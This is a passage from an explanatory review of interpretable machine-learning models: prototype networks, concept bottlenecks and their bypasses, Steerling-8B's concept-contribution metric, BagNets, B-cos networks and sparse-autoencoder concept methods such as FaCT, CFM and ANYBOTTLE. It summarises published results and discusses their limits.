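Sacha and colleagues combined two methods to improve the models. One sends each training photograph through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matching area masked, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This training closely resembles the test, which partly explains the good results. The other method covers random rectangles of the training photographs with grey or noise, without using the boxes. On its own, it reduced ProtoPNet's loss of similarity from 23.7 to 5.0 per cent and raised its accuracy on normal photographs from 76.4 to 78.6 per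 cent. That is fairly good evidence that much of the problem comes from how people train these models rather than from the design itself. ProtoPool, whose prototypes are shared between species, hardly improved with either method.

### Smaller receptive fields and better boxes

Carmichael and colleagues address this by limiting how much of the image a cell can depend on. Their model, PixPNet, uses only the earlier layers of a backbone, where receptive fields are small. An algorithm works out exactly which pixels each cell depends on, and the explanation shows that region instead of an enlarged heat map. PixPNet also has a simpler head than ProtoPNet. It adds up the similarities of a species' own ten prototypes without weights, so a complete explanation of one species' score on CUB has 10 numbers, compared with 4,000 for ProtoPNet.

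In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), Xu-Darme and colleagues evaluated several ways of drawing the patch for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. According to Baniecki and Biecek, the criteria were faithfulness and relevance.

Carmichael and colleagues tested their own regions against the enlarged heat maps. They started with an image of random noise and restored the pixels of the real photograph one at a time, beginning with those the map ranked highest. If the map is good, the similarity score should return to its original value after only a few pixels. The last two columns below show the percentage of pixels needed. All the backbones are from VGG, a family of older image networks, and the photographs are uncropped.

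| Backbone | Average receptive field (% of photograph) | Accuracy (%) | Pixels needed, exact regions (%) | Pixels needed, enlarged heat map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, cut early | 9.7 | 75.3 | 13.0 | 84.1 |
| VGG-16, cut early | 15.7 | 76.4 | 7.0 | 35.5 |
| VGG-19, cut early | 22.8 | 77.1 | 21.4 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16, cut late | 52.5 | 79.8 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| VGG-19, cut late | 70.4 | 80.1 | 43.4 | 92.9 |

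The exact regions did better for every backbone. In the third row, the enlarged heat map was so poor that almost the whole photograph had to be restored before the score recovered. The same network can therefore have a good or a bad explanation depending on how the patch is drawn. Carmichael and colleagues note that the original ProtoPNet paper didn't justify how it drew the patch, and that the great majority of papers on its successors don't discuss this step.

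Reducing the receptive field from 70 to 10 per cent of the photograph lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Carmichael and colleagues call PixPNet the only prototype network that truly locates parts of objects, a description that fits its early-cut versions much better than its most accurate one. The most accurate version reaches 81.8 per cent with a receptive field that covers the entire photograph. Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's published code uses accuracy on the test photographs to guide training, and that none of its successors' code sets aside separate photographs for this purpose. The accuracies in those papers are therefore probably a little too high.

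A further measure in the same paper counts a prototype as consistent if at least 80 per cent of its matches include the same annotated body part. Only 24.9 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes passed, compared with 63.1 per cent for TesNet and 66.9 per cent for the PixPNet with the smallest receptive field in Carmichael and colleagues' main comparison. The measure is fairly rough because it uses a fixed square of 72 × 72 pixels around each match, whatever the network, but the result casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' impression that ProtoPNet's prototypes generally match one recognisable part. In a related test with noisy photographs, PixPNet did worse than ProtoPNet, with its matches keeping the same parts 45.0 per cent of the time, compared with 58.9 per cent for ProtoPNet.

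A smaller receptive field shows the user where a match comes from but not what makes the two patches similar. A cell that depends only on the cardinal's head could still respond to its colour, its outline or the file's compression. Carmichael and colleagues list the gap between human and machine similarity as an open problem and say that human studies are needed.

### What people make of the matches

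Two groups tested such explanations on people earlier or at about the same time. In *HIVE* (2021), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested four methods with nearly 1,000 participants. Two were prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The others were Grad-CAM, the heat-map method that Jeon and colleagues used, and BagNet, a network that classifies images from small patches. The explanations made people trust the predictions, even wrong ones, but didn't help them enough to tell which were right.

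This result is serious for anyone who wants users to catch a model's mistakes. But it applies to all four methods, so it doesn't show that prototypes are worse than heat maps.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) criticises how *HIVE* examined prototypes. *HIVE* covered only two prototype networks on one dataset. It asked people for fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people haven't agreed on what each grade means, and it hid the similarity values that the models use. It also showed ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the real match is in the background.

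In their own study, Davoodi and colleagues outlined the exact area of each match and compared six prototype networks on birds, cars and seven groups of cats, dogs and related animals. They added ACE, a method that cuts images into pieces and groups the pieces by the features of an ordinary network. ACE doesn't classify anything, so it serves as a baseline. The participants were workers on Mechanical Turk who had to pass a qualification test with a perfect score. They did three tasks:

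1. They looked at prototypes from two methods and chose the one with the better highlighted patch, or both, or neither. A good patch had to contain relevant, identifying parts of the animal or car and nothing else.
2. They looked at two matches, each consisting of a prototype and the patch it matched, and chose the match whose patches were closer in concept, or both, or neither.
3. They saw a photograph with its ten best-matching prototypes and guessed which class the model had predicted.

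The table gives the percentage of prototypes people accepted, of matches they accepted as similar, and of predictions they guessed correctly.

| Method | Prototypes accepted | Matches accepted as similar | Predictions guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | |
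| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | |

Davoodi and colleagues picked the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction, but even for the best method, people accepted fewer than half of the matches. TesNet was only about 12 points ahead of ACE, which has no readable layer. Good prototypes didn't guarantee good matches either, since people accepted nine out of ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but only about a third of its matches.

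The 43 per cent figure, like the others in its column, may be too low. People always saw two matches side by side, so some may have chosen the closer one and left out another they would have accepted by itself. But the comparison between methods seems fairly solid. Davoodi and colleagues had first run the task on a separate set of matches, without the options "both" and "neither", and TesNet came first, ProtoPNet second and ACE last there too.

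The high scores in the last column are less encouraging for prototype networks than they look, because participants could have worked out the answer from the numbers beside the prototypes without looking at any of the pictures. These numbers gave each prototype's class and its similarity as a percentage of the best match's. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every photograph for which the ten best prototypes were not enough to reproduce the model's decision. This excluded most photographs for ProtoPool, because its decision stayed the same for only 12 per cent of photographs when it kept ten prototypes. Even when it kept 100 of its 202, the figure was 39 per cent.

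People could predict 96 per cent of ProtoPNet's decisions but saw a likeness in only 40 per cent of its matches. In Guide Labs' terms, the explanation was causally faithful, because the similarities did lead to the prediction, but much less semantically faithful, because the pictures often didn't show people what the similarities meant. The *HIVE* participants had a harder task than guessing the prediction. They had to judge whether it was right, and they needed informative pictures to do that.

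### Why the gap persists

The training loss is one reason for the low figures. A prototype network has to separate the classes, which only requires a patch to be closer to the right prototype than to any other. The two don't need to be close in absolute terms, or alike in a way that people would recognise. In an extreme case, Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on the seven groups of animals with one prototype for each. It was about 88 per cent accurate, but the prototypes looked very little like the patches they matched. Having few prototypes makes a model easier to read, but here it came with worse matches.

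They recommend looking at all the top prototypes for a prediction together, because better matches may appear below a poor one at the top of the list. This may help a careful user, but it also gives someone looking for a likeness more chances to find one.

Some later designs address what a match depends on. Baniecki and Biecek cite a 2025 method by Pach and colleagues that aligns prototypes with parts of objects and separates colour from other visual features. For the cardinal's crest, a user could learn whether the score came from the colour or from something else. Baniecki and Biecek accept that this makes convolutional prototype networks more interpretable. But they complain that researchers have settled on images of birds and cars, and that nobody has trained these networks on ImageNet, so the standard robustness tests can't be run on them.

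Davoodi and colleagues' percentages come from models that other researchers published between 2018 and 2022, all with a ResNet-18 backbone. Their study didn't include PIP-Net, PixPNet or ProtoViT, so people might accept more or fewer of the matches in those models. Better scores for consistency or spatial alignment would not show whether people accept the matches, because those tests measure where a match falls and whether it stays there. A prototype can match the same part of every bird for a reason no person would see.

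## How much of the prediction bypasses the named concepts

Named concepts can account for little of the prediction even when they are accurate, free of leakage and based on the right parts of a photograph. This can happen when a model has a bypass, which lets information other than the concepts reach the output. Builders add a bypass because a fixed list of concepts rarely contains everything the task needs.

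In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) measured how a short concept list affects accuracy. They kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 concepts in the animal dataset AwA2. The table gives several models' accuracy, in per cent, before anyone corrects a concept.

| Model | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
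| Ordinary network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear classifier given the true concepts | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Bottleneck with rounded scores, no bypass | 47.9 | 68.2 |
| Concept embedding model | 64.8 | 91.9 |
| Residual stochastic model | 68.2 | 91.8 |

On the animals, a linear classifier given the true values of all nine concepts is still 16 points less accurate than a network with no concepts, so better concept detection would not close the gap. (Such a classifier does unusually well on the birds because all birds of a species share the same concept values.) The last two models can use information beyond the named concepts, and they recover nearly all of the lost accuracy.

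A bypass doesn't always help. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of two types of imaginary robot, so they knew which concepts mattered and which were missing. One relevant concept was whether a robot's feet were pointy or flat. The feet came in ten styles, but the training pictures showed only six, and the concept list named those six. In the test, 40 per cent of the robots had feet in an unlisted style. With every listed concept corrected, a bottleneck without a bypass classified 77 per cent of these robots correctly and 92 per cent of the others. Three other designs could use information beyond the list, but none beat an ordinary network, which reached 88 per cent accuracy.

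### Vectors, added predictors and residual units

A concept embedding model keeps one place per concept but fills it with a vector instead of a single number. In the version that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, the network computes two vectors from the photograph for each concept, e⁺ for "present" and e⁻ for "absent". It then mixes them according to the predicted probability p:

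concept vector = p × e⁺ + (1 − p) × e⁻

If a user confirms that the bird has a crest, p becomes 1, but e⁺ still comes from the photograph and may contain any information the network extracted from it. With a linear head, one can calculate exactly how many points the crest's vector adds to a species' score. Suppose it adds 5 points when p is 1 and 3 when p is 0. Then 2 of the 5 points depend on whether the crest is marked as present. The other 3 don't correspond to any named concept, even though the explanation lists them under "crest".

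Parisini and colleagues used these models as a case study for their leakage measures. They found leakage between concepts, in addition to the leakage about the label that the design deliberately allows.

Such vectors can also hold information that the model barely uses, as the robots show. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a probe to tell pointy feet from flat ones using the vectors of robots with unlisted foot styles, and it was 99 per cent accurate. A probe trained only on the listed styles was between 30 and 90 per cent accurate on the unlisted ones. The vectors contained the missing concept, but in a form that a predictor trained on the listed styles could not reliably use.

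Some post-hoc bottlenecks have a simpler bypass. A second predictor reads the backbone's features z directly, and the model adds its output r(z) to the sum from the concepts:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ + r(z)

The concept terms remain exact, and one can report r(z) next to them for every prediction. Each concept's name applies only to its own term. The formula does not limit the size of r(z). Since an ordinary classifier needs only z, r(z) could produce the whole answer by itself.

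The residual stochastic model, published in October 2026, adds unnamed yes-or-no units beside the concepts, 20 of them in the standard version. It is meant to solve a problem with corrections. In most models with a bypass, a user who corrects the crest leaves the unnamed part as it was, even if that part was based on the same mistake. Marcou and colleagues therefore treat the raw scores of concepts and unnamed units as draws from one joint normal distribution. Its covariances describe which scores tend to be high together. For one concept c and one unnamed unit r, a correction moves the expected score of r to

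mean of r + (covariance of r and c ÷ variance of c) × (corrected c − mean of c)

Suppose the crest's score has a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, the unnamed unit's score has a mean of 0.5, and their covariance is 1. Setting the crest's score to 3 moves the unit's score from 0.5 to 0.5 + ½ × 3 = 2, which raises the probability that the unit is on from about 62 to 88 per cent.

The head is linear, so every concept and every unnamed unit adds its own exact term to the prediction. But a reader can't use the crest's weight to predict the effect of correcting the crest, because the correction also changes some of the unnamed terms. Correcting all 22 bird concepts raised accuracy above 90 per cent. A linear classifier using the true concepts alone reaches only 84.9 per cent, so the unnamed units were still contributing.

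Marcou and colleagues also tried 500 unnamed units. Correcting the concepts then barely changed the accuracy, unless training included a loss term like Espinosa Zarlenga's. The concept scores were about equally accurate with and without that term, so checking them alone would not have revealed that, without the term, the predictions barely depended on the concepts.

### Steerling-8B

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs with about eight billion parameters, is the largest model of this kind in the literature covered here. It fills in masked words in blocks instead of always predicting the next word. At each position, the backbone produces a hidden state h, a vector of roughly 4,000 numbers (inferred from the memory savings the developers report). An ordinary language model would pass h straight to its last layer, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score.

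Steerling-8B first divides h into three parts. One small network estimates how strongly each of more than 33,000 known concepts is present. These have names, and their training labels come from an automatic annotator that marked passages of text. Every concept also has a learned vector, and the known part k̂ is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its estimated strength. A second network does the same for about 100,000 discovered concepts, which have no labels in training, and gives the part û. The residual is whatever is left over:

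ε = h − k̂ − û

The last layer is linear, so if W is its vector of weights for a word, the word's score is exactly

k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

In the later stages of training, Madsen and colleagues limited each position to 32 known and 128 discovered concepts. To see why the model preferred a word, a reader therefore has to check at most 160 concept terms, plus the residual.

Adding the three parts gives k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h, so in normal use the last layer receives exactly the hidden state that the backbone produced, as if there were no concept layer. If someone replaced all the concept vectors with random ones, the residual would absorb the difference and the model would write the same text. A score of 10 that had split into 7, 2 and 1 might then split into −4, 5 and 9, which still adds up exactly. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the model relies on its concepts.

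*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design that passed only k̂ + û to the last layer, so it lost anything the two sets of concepts missed. The 2026 paper reports that the developers kept the residual because leaving it out reduced the model's abilities too much in a trial with about a billion parameters.

Any real dependence on the concepts has to come from training. One loss term pushes the discovered part towards whatever the labelled concepts leave unexplained. Training also randomly drops 10 per cent of the residual, and later 30 per cent, which encourages the model to work without it. However, to save memory, Madsen and colleagues built all of the discovered part's roughly 100,000 vectors from combinations of 256 shared ones, so û can vary in at most 256 independent directions out of roughly 4,000.

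The residual also complicates interventions. If a user lowers the strength of a known concept and the program then recalculates the residual ε, the new residual makes up the difference and the output stays the same. The change affects the output only if the program keeps the old residual. The developers usually steer the model another way, by adding a concept's vector to the hidden states in several earlier layers.

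The researchers tested this on 72 random concepts and had another language model score how clearly each concept appeared in the text, from 0 to 2. Before the final stages of training, the average was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt described the concept, and 1.07 with steering. But steering lowered the quality of the writing to 0.97 on the same scale, compared with 1.59 with a prompt. About a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers pushed them, which they link to rarer concepts. Further training that included steering raised the concept score to 1.25 and the quality score to 1.06.

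*Steerling-8B*, a post on the forum site GreaterWrong, doubts that the concepts affect the model's decisions. Guide Labs trained the concept scores to match labels, which could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect. In the steering results, adding a concept's vector does change the text, which is evidence against the strongest form of this objection. But those results don't show whether a concept was the reason the model chose a word without steering. Removing the known part from ordinary predictions, while keeping the other two, would test that more directly.

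Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, had averages between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. The other models' scores come from published reports, but Guide Labs ran the Steerling-8B tests itself and also measured the coverage figures below.

### What a coverage figure counts

Coverage in the strict sense counts only variables with a human description. For Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues measure something broader, which they call concept contribution:

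(|known| + |discovered|) ÷ (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

Each entry is that part's contribution to a word's score, and the bars denote absolute values. The average over held-out texts rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during the main stage of training and reached 0.876 after a further stage, so the residual still accounts for about an eighth.

It is unclear whether the residual would disappear in a larger model. The researchers trained smaller versions across a thousandfold range of computation, and the concepts' share rose with scale. A curve based on computation alone approaches a share of 1 and predicted 0.915 for Steerling-8B. A second curve, which treats the number of parameters and the amount of text separately, levels off at 0.864 and predicted 0.844. The measured share lies between the two predictions, but the second curve fits the small models better, explaining 88 per cent of the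 variation between them, against 50 per cent for the first.

The figure of 0.876 also counts known and discovered concepts together. The invented scores below show why this matters.

| | Word A | Word B | Word C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Discovered concepts | 2 | 7 | −5 |
| Residual | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Concept contribution | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Known concepts alone | 70% | 20% | 50% |

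Words A and B have the same concept contribution, but most of A's score comes from concepts that had names before training began, while most of B's comes from concepts that nobody has described yet. Word C has the highest concept contribution of the three, but its known and discovered parts nearly cancel, and together they supply only 1 of the 2 points in its score.

Unnamed variables can easily give high coverage. If one called ResNet-50's 2,048 learned features "discovered concepts" and excluded the fixed offset for each label, the concept contribution would be 100 per cent. A discovered concept properly counts towards coverage only when someone has described it correctly.

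Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains how the company tries to interpret discovered concepts. It multiplies a concept's vector by the weights of the last layer to see which words the concept promotes most. One discovered concept promoted British spellings, and another promoted words for "you" in six languages. Discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's own vectors, while known concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45. But a language model rated the lists of promoted words about equally crisp for both groups.

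The same caution applies to the known concepts, though less strongly. A language model rated how well their names match the words they promote, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. This rating checks a concept's effect on the output but not whether the concept becomes active only in texts that contain it, so a concept could promote the right words and still respond to something else in the text.

The division between known and discovered concepts can also shift. Training penalises linear correlation between the two parts, but late in the main stage they began to encode overlapping information. A further stage reduced the overlap, and instruction tuning increased it again. When both parts carry the same information, the share credited to each depends partly on how training divided that information between them.

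Finally, the share of one word's score is not the share of the choice between words. Suppose a sports report could continue with "goal" or "match":

| | "goal" | "match" | Lead of "goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Discovered concepts | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Residual | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Score | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

A known concept such as "football" may raise the scores of both words equally, as the red breast did for the cardinal and the tanager. Concepts contribute 90 per cent of the score for "goal", but the residual supplies 2.5 of the 3 points by which "goal" leads the other word. To show how much of a decision the concepts explain, a coverage figure would have to compare the leading candidates and report known and discovered concepts separately.

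### Low leakage without using the concepts

Measuring leakage instead does not avoid these difficulties, even though a model whose concept scores contain nothing extra seems to be using them as intended. The robot experiments show why. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated Parisini and colleagues' two leakage scores for four designs, all trained with the incomplete list of foot styles.

The last column comes from a separate test, in which the researchers rounded some of each model's concept predictions to yes or no. Rounding didn't change any yes-or-no answer, so a model that used only those answers should have kept its accuracy.

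| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts | Change in accuracy after receiving its own answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 |

The energy-based bottleneck has almost no leakage. But until a user corrects something, it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores can be clean because the prediction doesn't depend on them. Both leakage measures examine what the scores contain, and neither examines whether the label predictor used them. (The leakage figures come from a single training run, so small differences between the designs may not mean much.)

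The own-answers test detects the bypass. When someone intervenes, the energy-based model switches to predicting from its concepts, and its accuracy on the affected robots drops by 6 points. With concept labels from CLIP instead of the true labels, the drop was 44.5 points. The ordinary bottleneck has some leakage in the table but loses no accuracy in the test, which suggests that its head already worked with rounded answers and did not use the extra information. The test therefore measures something that leakage scores miss, but it cannot distinguish information hidden in a concept score from information that reached the prediction by another route.

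Correcting the concepts can reveal the same problem. With a complete list of concepts, the energy-based model was 87.3 per cent accurate before any correction. Allowing one perfect correction per robot lowered this to 85.0 per cent, because the correction replaced a good prediction from the image with a poorer one from the concepts. Correcting all the concepts the procedure selected raised accuracy to 91.0 per cent.

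A model with no built-in bypass can also rely on information outside its named concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a label-free bottleneck, whose concept labels come from CLIP, on 25 of the CUB bird species. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent when they replaced its concept scores with human annotations. The same replacement raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on the human annotations from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent. The annotations for single photographs are noisy, and each figure comes from one training run, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. Even so, a fall of 40 points suggests that the label-free model recognised many of the birds by something other than the attributes it listed.

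## Whether the feature extractor can itself be made readable

If a label-free model recognises birds by something other than its listed attributes, we have to look in the backbone to find out what, because no change to the head will reveal it. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the backbone more readable. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) agree with the critics about earlier concept and prototype models, whose feature extractor they call "still uninterpretable". Their model is one of several attempts to solve this problem.

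### Limiting what a feature can depend on

One approach leaves the backbone's calculations unexplained but restricts their input. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) replaces most of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 ones, which look at a single position and so don't widen the receptive field. In the resulting BagNets, each vector of 2,048 features depends on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear layer turns the features of each square into a score for every class, and the model's final score for a class is the exact average of that class's scores across the photograph.

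BagNets using squares 33 pixels wide, each covering about 2 per cent of a photograph of the usual size, ranked the right label among their top five for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel squares, the figure was 80.5 per cent. Brendel and Bethge report 90.1 per cent for VGG-16, an ordinary network, apparently by the same measure. BagNets are also slower, processing about 155 images a second compared with 570 for ResNet-50.

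The contribution maps showed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers in front of a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. One model misclassified a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of the green cucumber beside it. The rule for combining squares is simple enough that we can predict other mistakes from it. For example, a picture of five separate wheels would contain more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

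Ordinary networks may work partly like BagNets. VGG-16 reached 79.4 per cent accuracy on photographs scrambled into textures, which keep local patterns but destroy the overall shape. Its class scores correlated at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet, but deeper networks combined distant parts of the image more.

The map for the tench shows that the fingers mattered but not how the network detected them. Brendel and Bethge use "interpretability" only for the way evidence from small patches adds up to a decision. A 33-pixel colour square contains 3,267 numbers, and dozens of layers turn them into features that nobody has named. Limiting each feature to a small patch is still useful, and PixPNet does the same for prototypes. If a score for "crest" comes from a square that contains only the cardinal's head, a bird feeder elsewhere in the photograph can't have produced it.

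### Layers that collapse into one linear map

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed the calculation itself. A unit in an ordinary network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first scales its weights w to a length of 1, and then calculates

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The cosine is 1 when the input x and the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The unit is linear when B = 1, and a higher B makes its output shrink faster as the angle between x and the weights grows.

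For any given image, the cosines are just numbers, so each layer multiplies its input by a fixed table of weights. Multiplying the tables for all the layers together gives a single table W(x), and the whole network becomes

f(x) = W(x) x

A toy network with two pixels and B = 2 shows how this works. The first layer has two units, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), and the last layer has one unit, with weights (0.8, 0.6).

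| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 3 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| First-layer outputs | 5 and 0 | 4.61 and 0.39 |
| Network output | 3.20 | 3.33 |
| Weights in the single table | 0.384 and 0.512 | 0.505 and 0.436 |
| Contribution of each pixel | 1.15 and 2.05 | 2.02 and 1.31 |

For image A, 0.384 × 3 + 0.512 × 4 = 3.20, which is exactly the network's output. The same calculation works for any unit in any layer, so it can also trace an intermediate feature back to the pixels.

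Collapsing the network into a linear map explains little by itself. Böhle and colleagues point out that a linear map also summarises an ordinary network with ReLU units (which set negative values to zero) for each image, but that people generally can't make sense of it. The work on self-explaining networks showed that one can write any opaque score as a sum with coefficients that depend on the input. In a B-cos network, however, a unit can produce a large output only if its weights line up with its input. Training rewards large scores for the right class, so the weights turn towards patterns typical of that class. When drawn as a picture, the weights for a class then tend to resemble the relevant parts of the object.

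To keep this pressure, Böhle and colleagues removed the ReLU steps and the layers that normalise activations. They report that B-cos versions of four common network designs performed about as well on ImageNet as the originals. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the method to transformers and describes the loss in performance as small. *COMIX* (2025) uses a B-cos backbone for prototype explanations.

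The contributions add up to the output, but they don't necessarily show what would happen if a pixel changed. According to the contributions, setting the first pixel of image A to 0 should leave an output of 2.05. The actual output is 0.48, because the change also alters the cosines, and therefore the whole table. For a change of this size, the toy network fails Guide Labs' condition of agreement, although its explanation reproduces the original output exactly.

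### Tracing concepts to pixels and to the output

A B-cos map links pixels directly to class scores, without identifying any concepts in between. FaCT adds concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that approximates a feature vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder calculates a strength for every entry and keeps only the largest few. Its decoder multiplies each remaining strength by that entry's vector and adds the results. Training makes this sum as close as possible to the original vector. Training doesn't specify what the entries should represent, but limiting each image patch to a few of them may lead an entry to represent something recognisable, such as fur or a helmet.

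Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took finished B-cos networks, kept their weights fixed and inserted autoencoders with 8,192 or 16,384 entries at various layers. At most layers, each position in the feature grid could use between 8 and 32 of them. Only the rebuilt vector goes on to the next layer, so whatever the dictionary misses is lost. (Steerling-8B, by contrast, keeps the remainder as a bypass.) The autoencoder has no offsets, because an offset would be part of the sum without belonging to any pixel. Two exact sums follow:

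class score = sum of the concepts' contributions

concept strength = sum of the pixels' contributions

The same kind of sum also links concepts in different layers. In one example, an early concept for curves contributed 2.9 per cent of a later concept for wheels, and an early concept for yellow contributed 4.3 per cent of the score for "school bus". The traces can also help explain mistakes. When a model classified a photograph of basketball as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs had raised the scores of both sports.

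FaCT was less accurate than the same B-cos network without concepts, by under 3 points on ImageNet and under 1 point on CUB. It took at most 112 seconds for 50,000 images, up from 104.

To check the contributions, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts one at a time, starting with the largest contribution. The class score fell faster than when they used older importance measures to choose the order. At an early layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few deletions. The deleted concepts were active on every image, and the researchers suspect that they encode the average feature vector. Such concepts belong in every explanation but give a reader no information about a particular photograph. The contributions still gave the best order when the researchers did not delete these concepts. The test shows that concepts with large contributions matter, but not that a contribution predicts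 how much the class score will change when its concept is deleted.

In a study with 38 volunteers, people rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than single channels of a B-cos network. Maps of the contributing pixels raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point out of five. However, the researchers' plot compares ratings for concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without maps, and ratings picked for being low tend to rise on a second measurement even if nothing has changed. The researchers acknowledge that exact traces don't guarantee interpretable concepts. Some of FaCT's concepts got low ratings, and nobody knows whether a model without them could be as accurate.

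### Locating evidence and explaining a computation

Suppose a pixel map shows that a cardinal's crest score of 0.80 came almost entirely from pixels on the crest. This resolves the worry about the garden feeder, but like PixPNet's small receptive fields, the map does not show which properties of the crest the network responded to. Someone who could explain the computation would know these properties and how the backbone's layers combine them, and could predict the score for a grey or flattened crest before running the model.

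BagNets locate evidence by limiting where it can come from, while B-cos networks do so by tracing it exactly. In Creel's terms, a B-cos map provides run transparency, but it does not show the general rule the network follows, because another photograph would produce a different map.

FaCT goes further by tracing which simpler concepts in an earlier layer contribute to a later one. For a wheel, these might be curves, dark rings and spokes. Their proportions depend on coefficients that change with the image, so each list of contributions covers only one photograph, and a reader has to compare lists to look for a general rule. The two layers are also connected by a long chain of B-cos units that people can trace but have not described. None of the methods discussed here recovers a general rule for how a backbone computes a concept or prototype score, though FaCT comes closest.

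### Concepts found in an ordinary backbone

Other researchers leave an ordinary backbone unchanged and use a sparse autoencoder to supply the concepts for a readable head. Discover-then-Name (2024) does this with CLIP. It names each vector in the autoencoder's dictionary after the word or phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to it in direction (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *CFM*).

CFM ("concept foundation model") applies an autoencoder to each patch of the photograph, with a dictionary of 8,192 concepts, 12 of them per patch. It also arranges concepts into families. For example, "turtle" becomes a parent of "turtle shell" if it is nearly always active wherever "turtle shell" is. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of several heads on the same type of CLIP backbone. Places365 is a collection of scene photographs.

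| Head | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier without concepts | 80.2 | 55.1 |
| Discover-then-Name | 79.5 | 55.1 |
| CFM | 78.9 | 55.4 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 75.4 | 50.6 |

Both autoencoder methods lose about a point of accuracy or less. But judging by the random-concept tests, 8,192 concepts would probably give high accuracy whatever they meant. A study with human raters is better evidence of readability. The raters looked at the images that most strongly activated 1,000 of CFM's concepts, and they rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent.

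*When AI reveals what it sees* (idw, November 2026), a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, describes CFM as adding "an explanatory layer" to existing vision models. That description is fair, since CFM puts a readable layer on a backbone that stays opaque. All four developers of FaCT also worked on CFM, but CFM doesn't have a B-cos backbone.

The press release also claims that the system "shows the image regions on which those results are based", but CFM's maps show where a concept is active, which isn't necessarily where the evidence came from. CFM's backbone is a vision transformer, so the vector for one patch can draw on every other patch. Wittenmayer and colleagues then smooth each patch's vector by pooling it with those of similar patches, which adds some information from elsewhere in the photograph. This makes the maps cleaner, but they have the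 same weakness as ProtoPNet's enlarged heat maps.

### Keeping only the concepts a task needs

Thousands of concepts are too many for anyone to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *ANYBOTTLE*, start from a similar dictionary and select a small part of it for each task. They first train an opaque classifier, the teacher, on the frozen backbone. Each round of selection has four steps:

1. They find the inputs on which the concepts chosen so far reproduce the teacher's output worst.
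2. They look for parts of those inputs that influence the teacher but not the current concept model.
3. They list the unused concepts that are most active in those parts.
4. They add the listed concept that best accounts for the remaining error.

For the last step, let R be the table of differences between the teacher's outputs and the best linear prediction from the current concepts, and let cⱼ list the strength of concept j on every input. The chosen concept has the highest value of

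‖cⱼᵀR‖ ÷ ‖cⱼ‖

so it is the one whose ups and downs most closely follow what the model still gets wrong.

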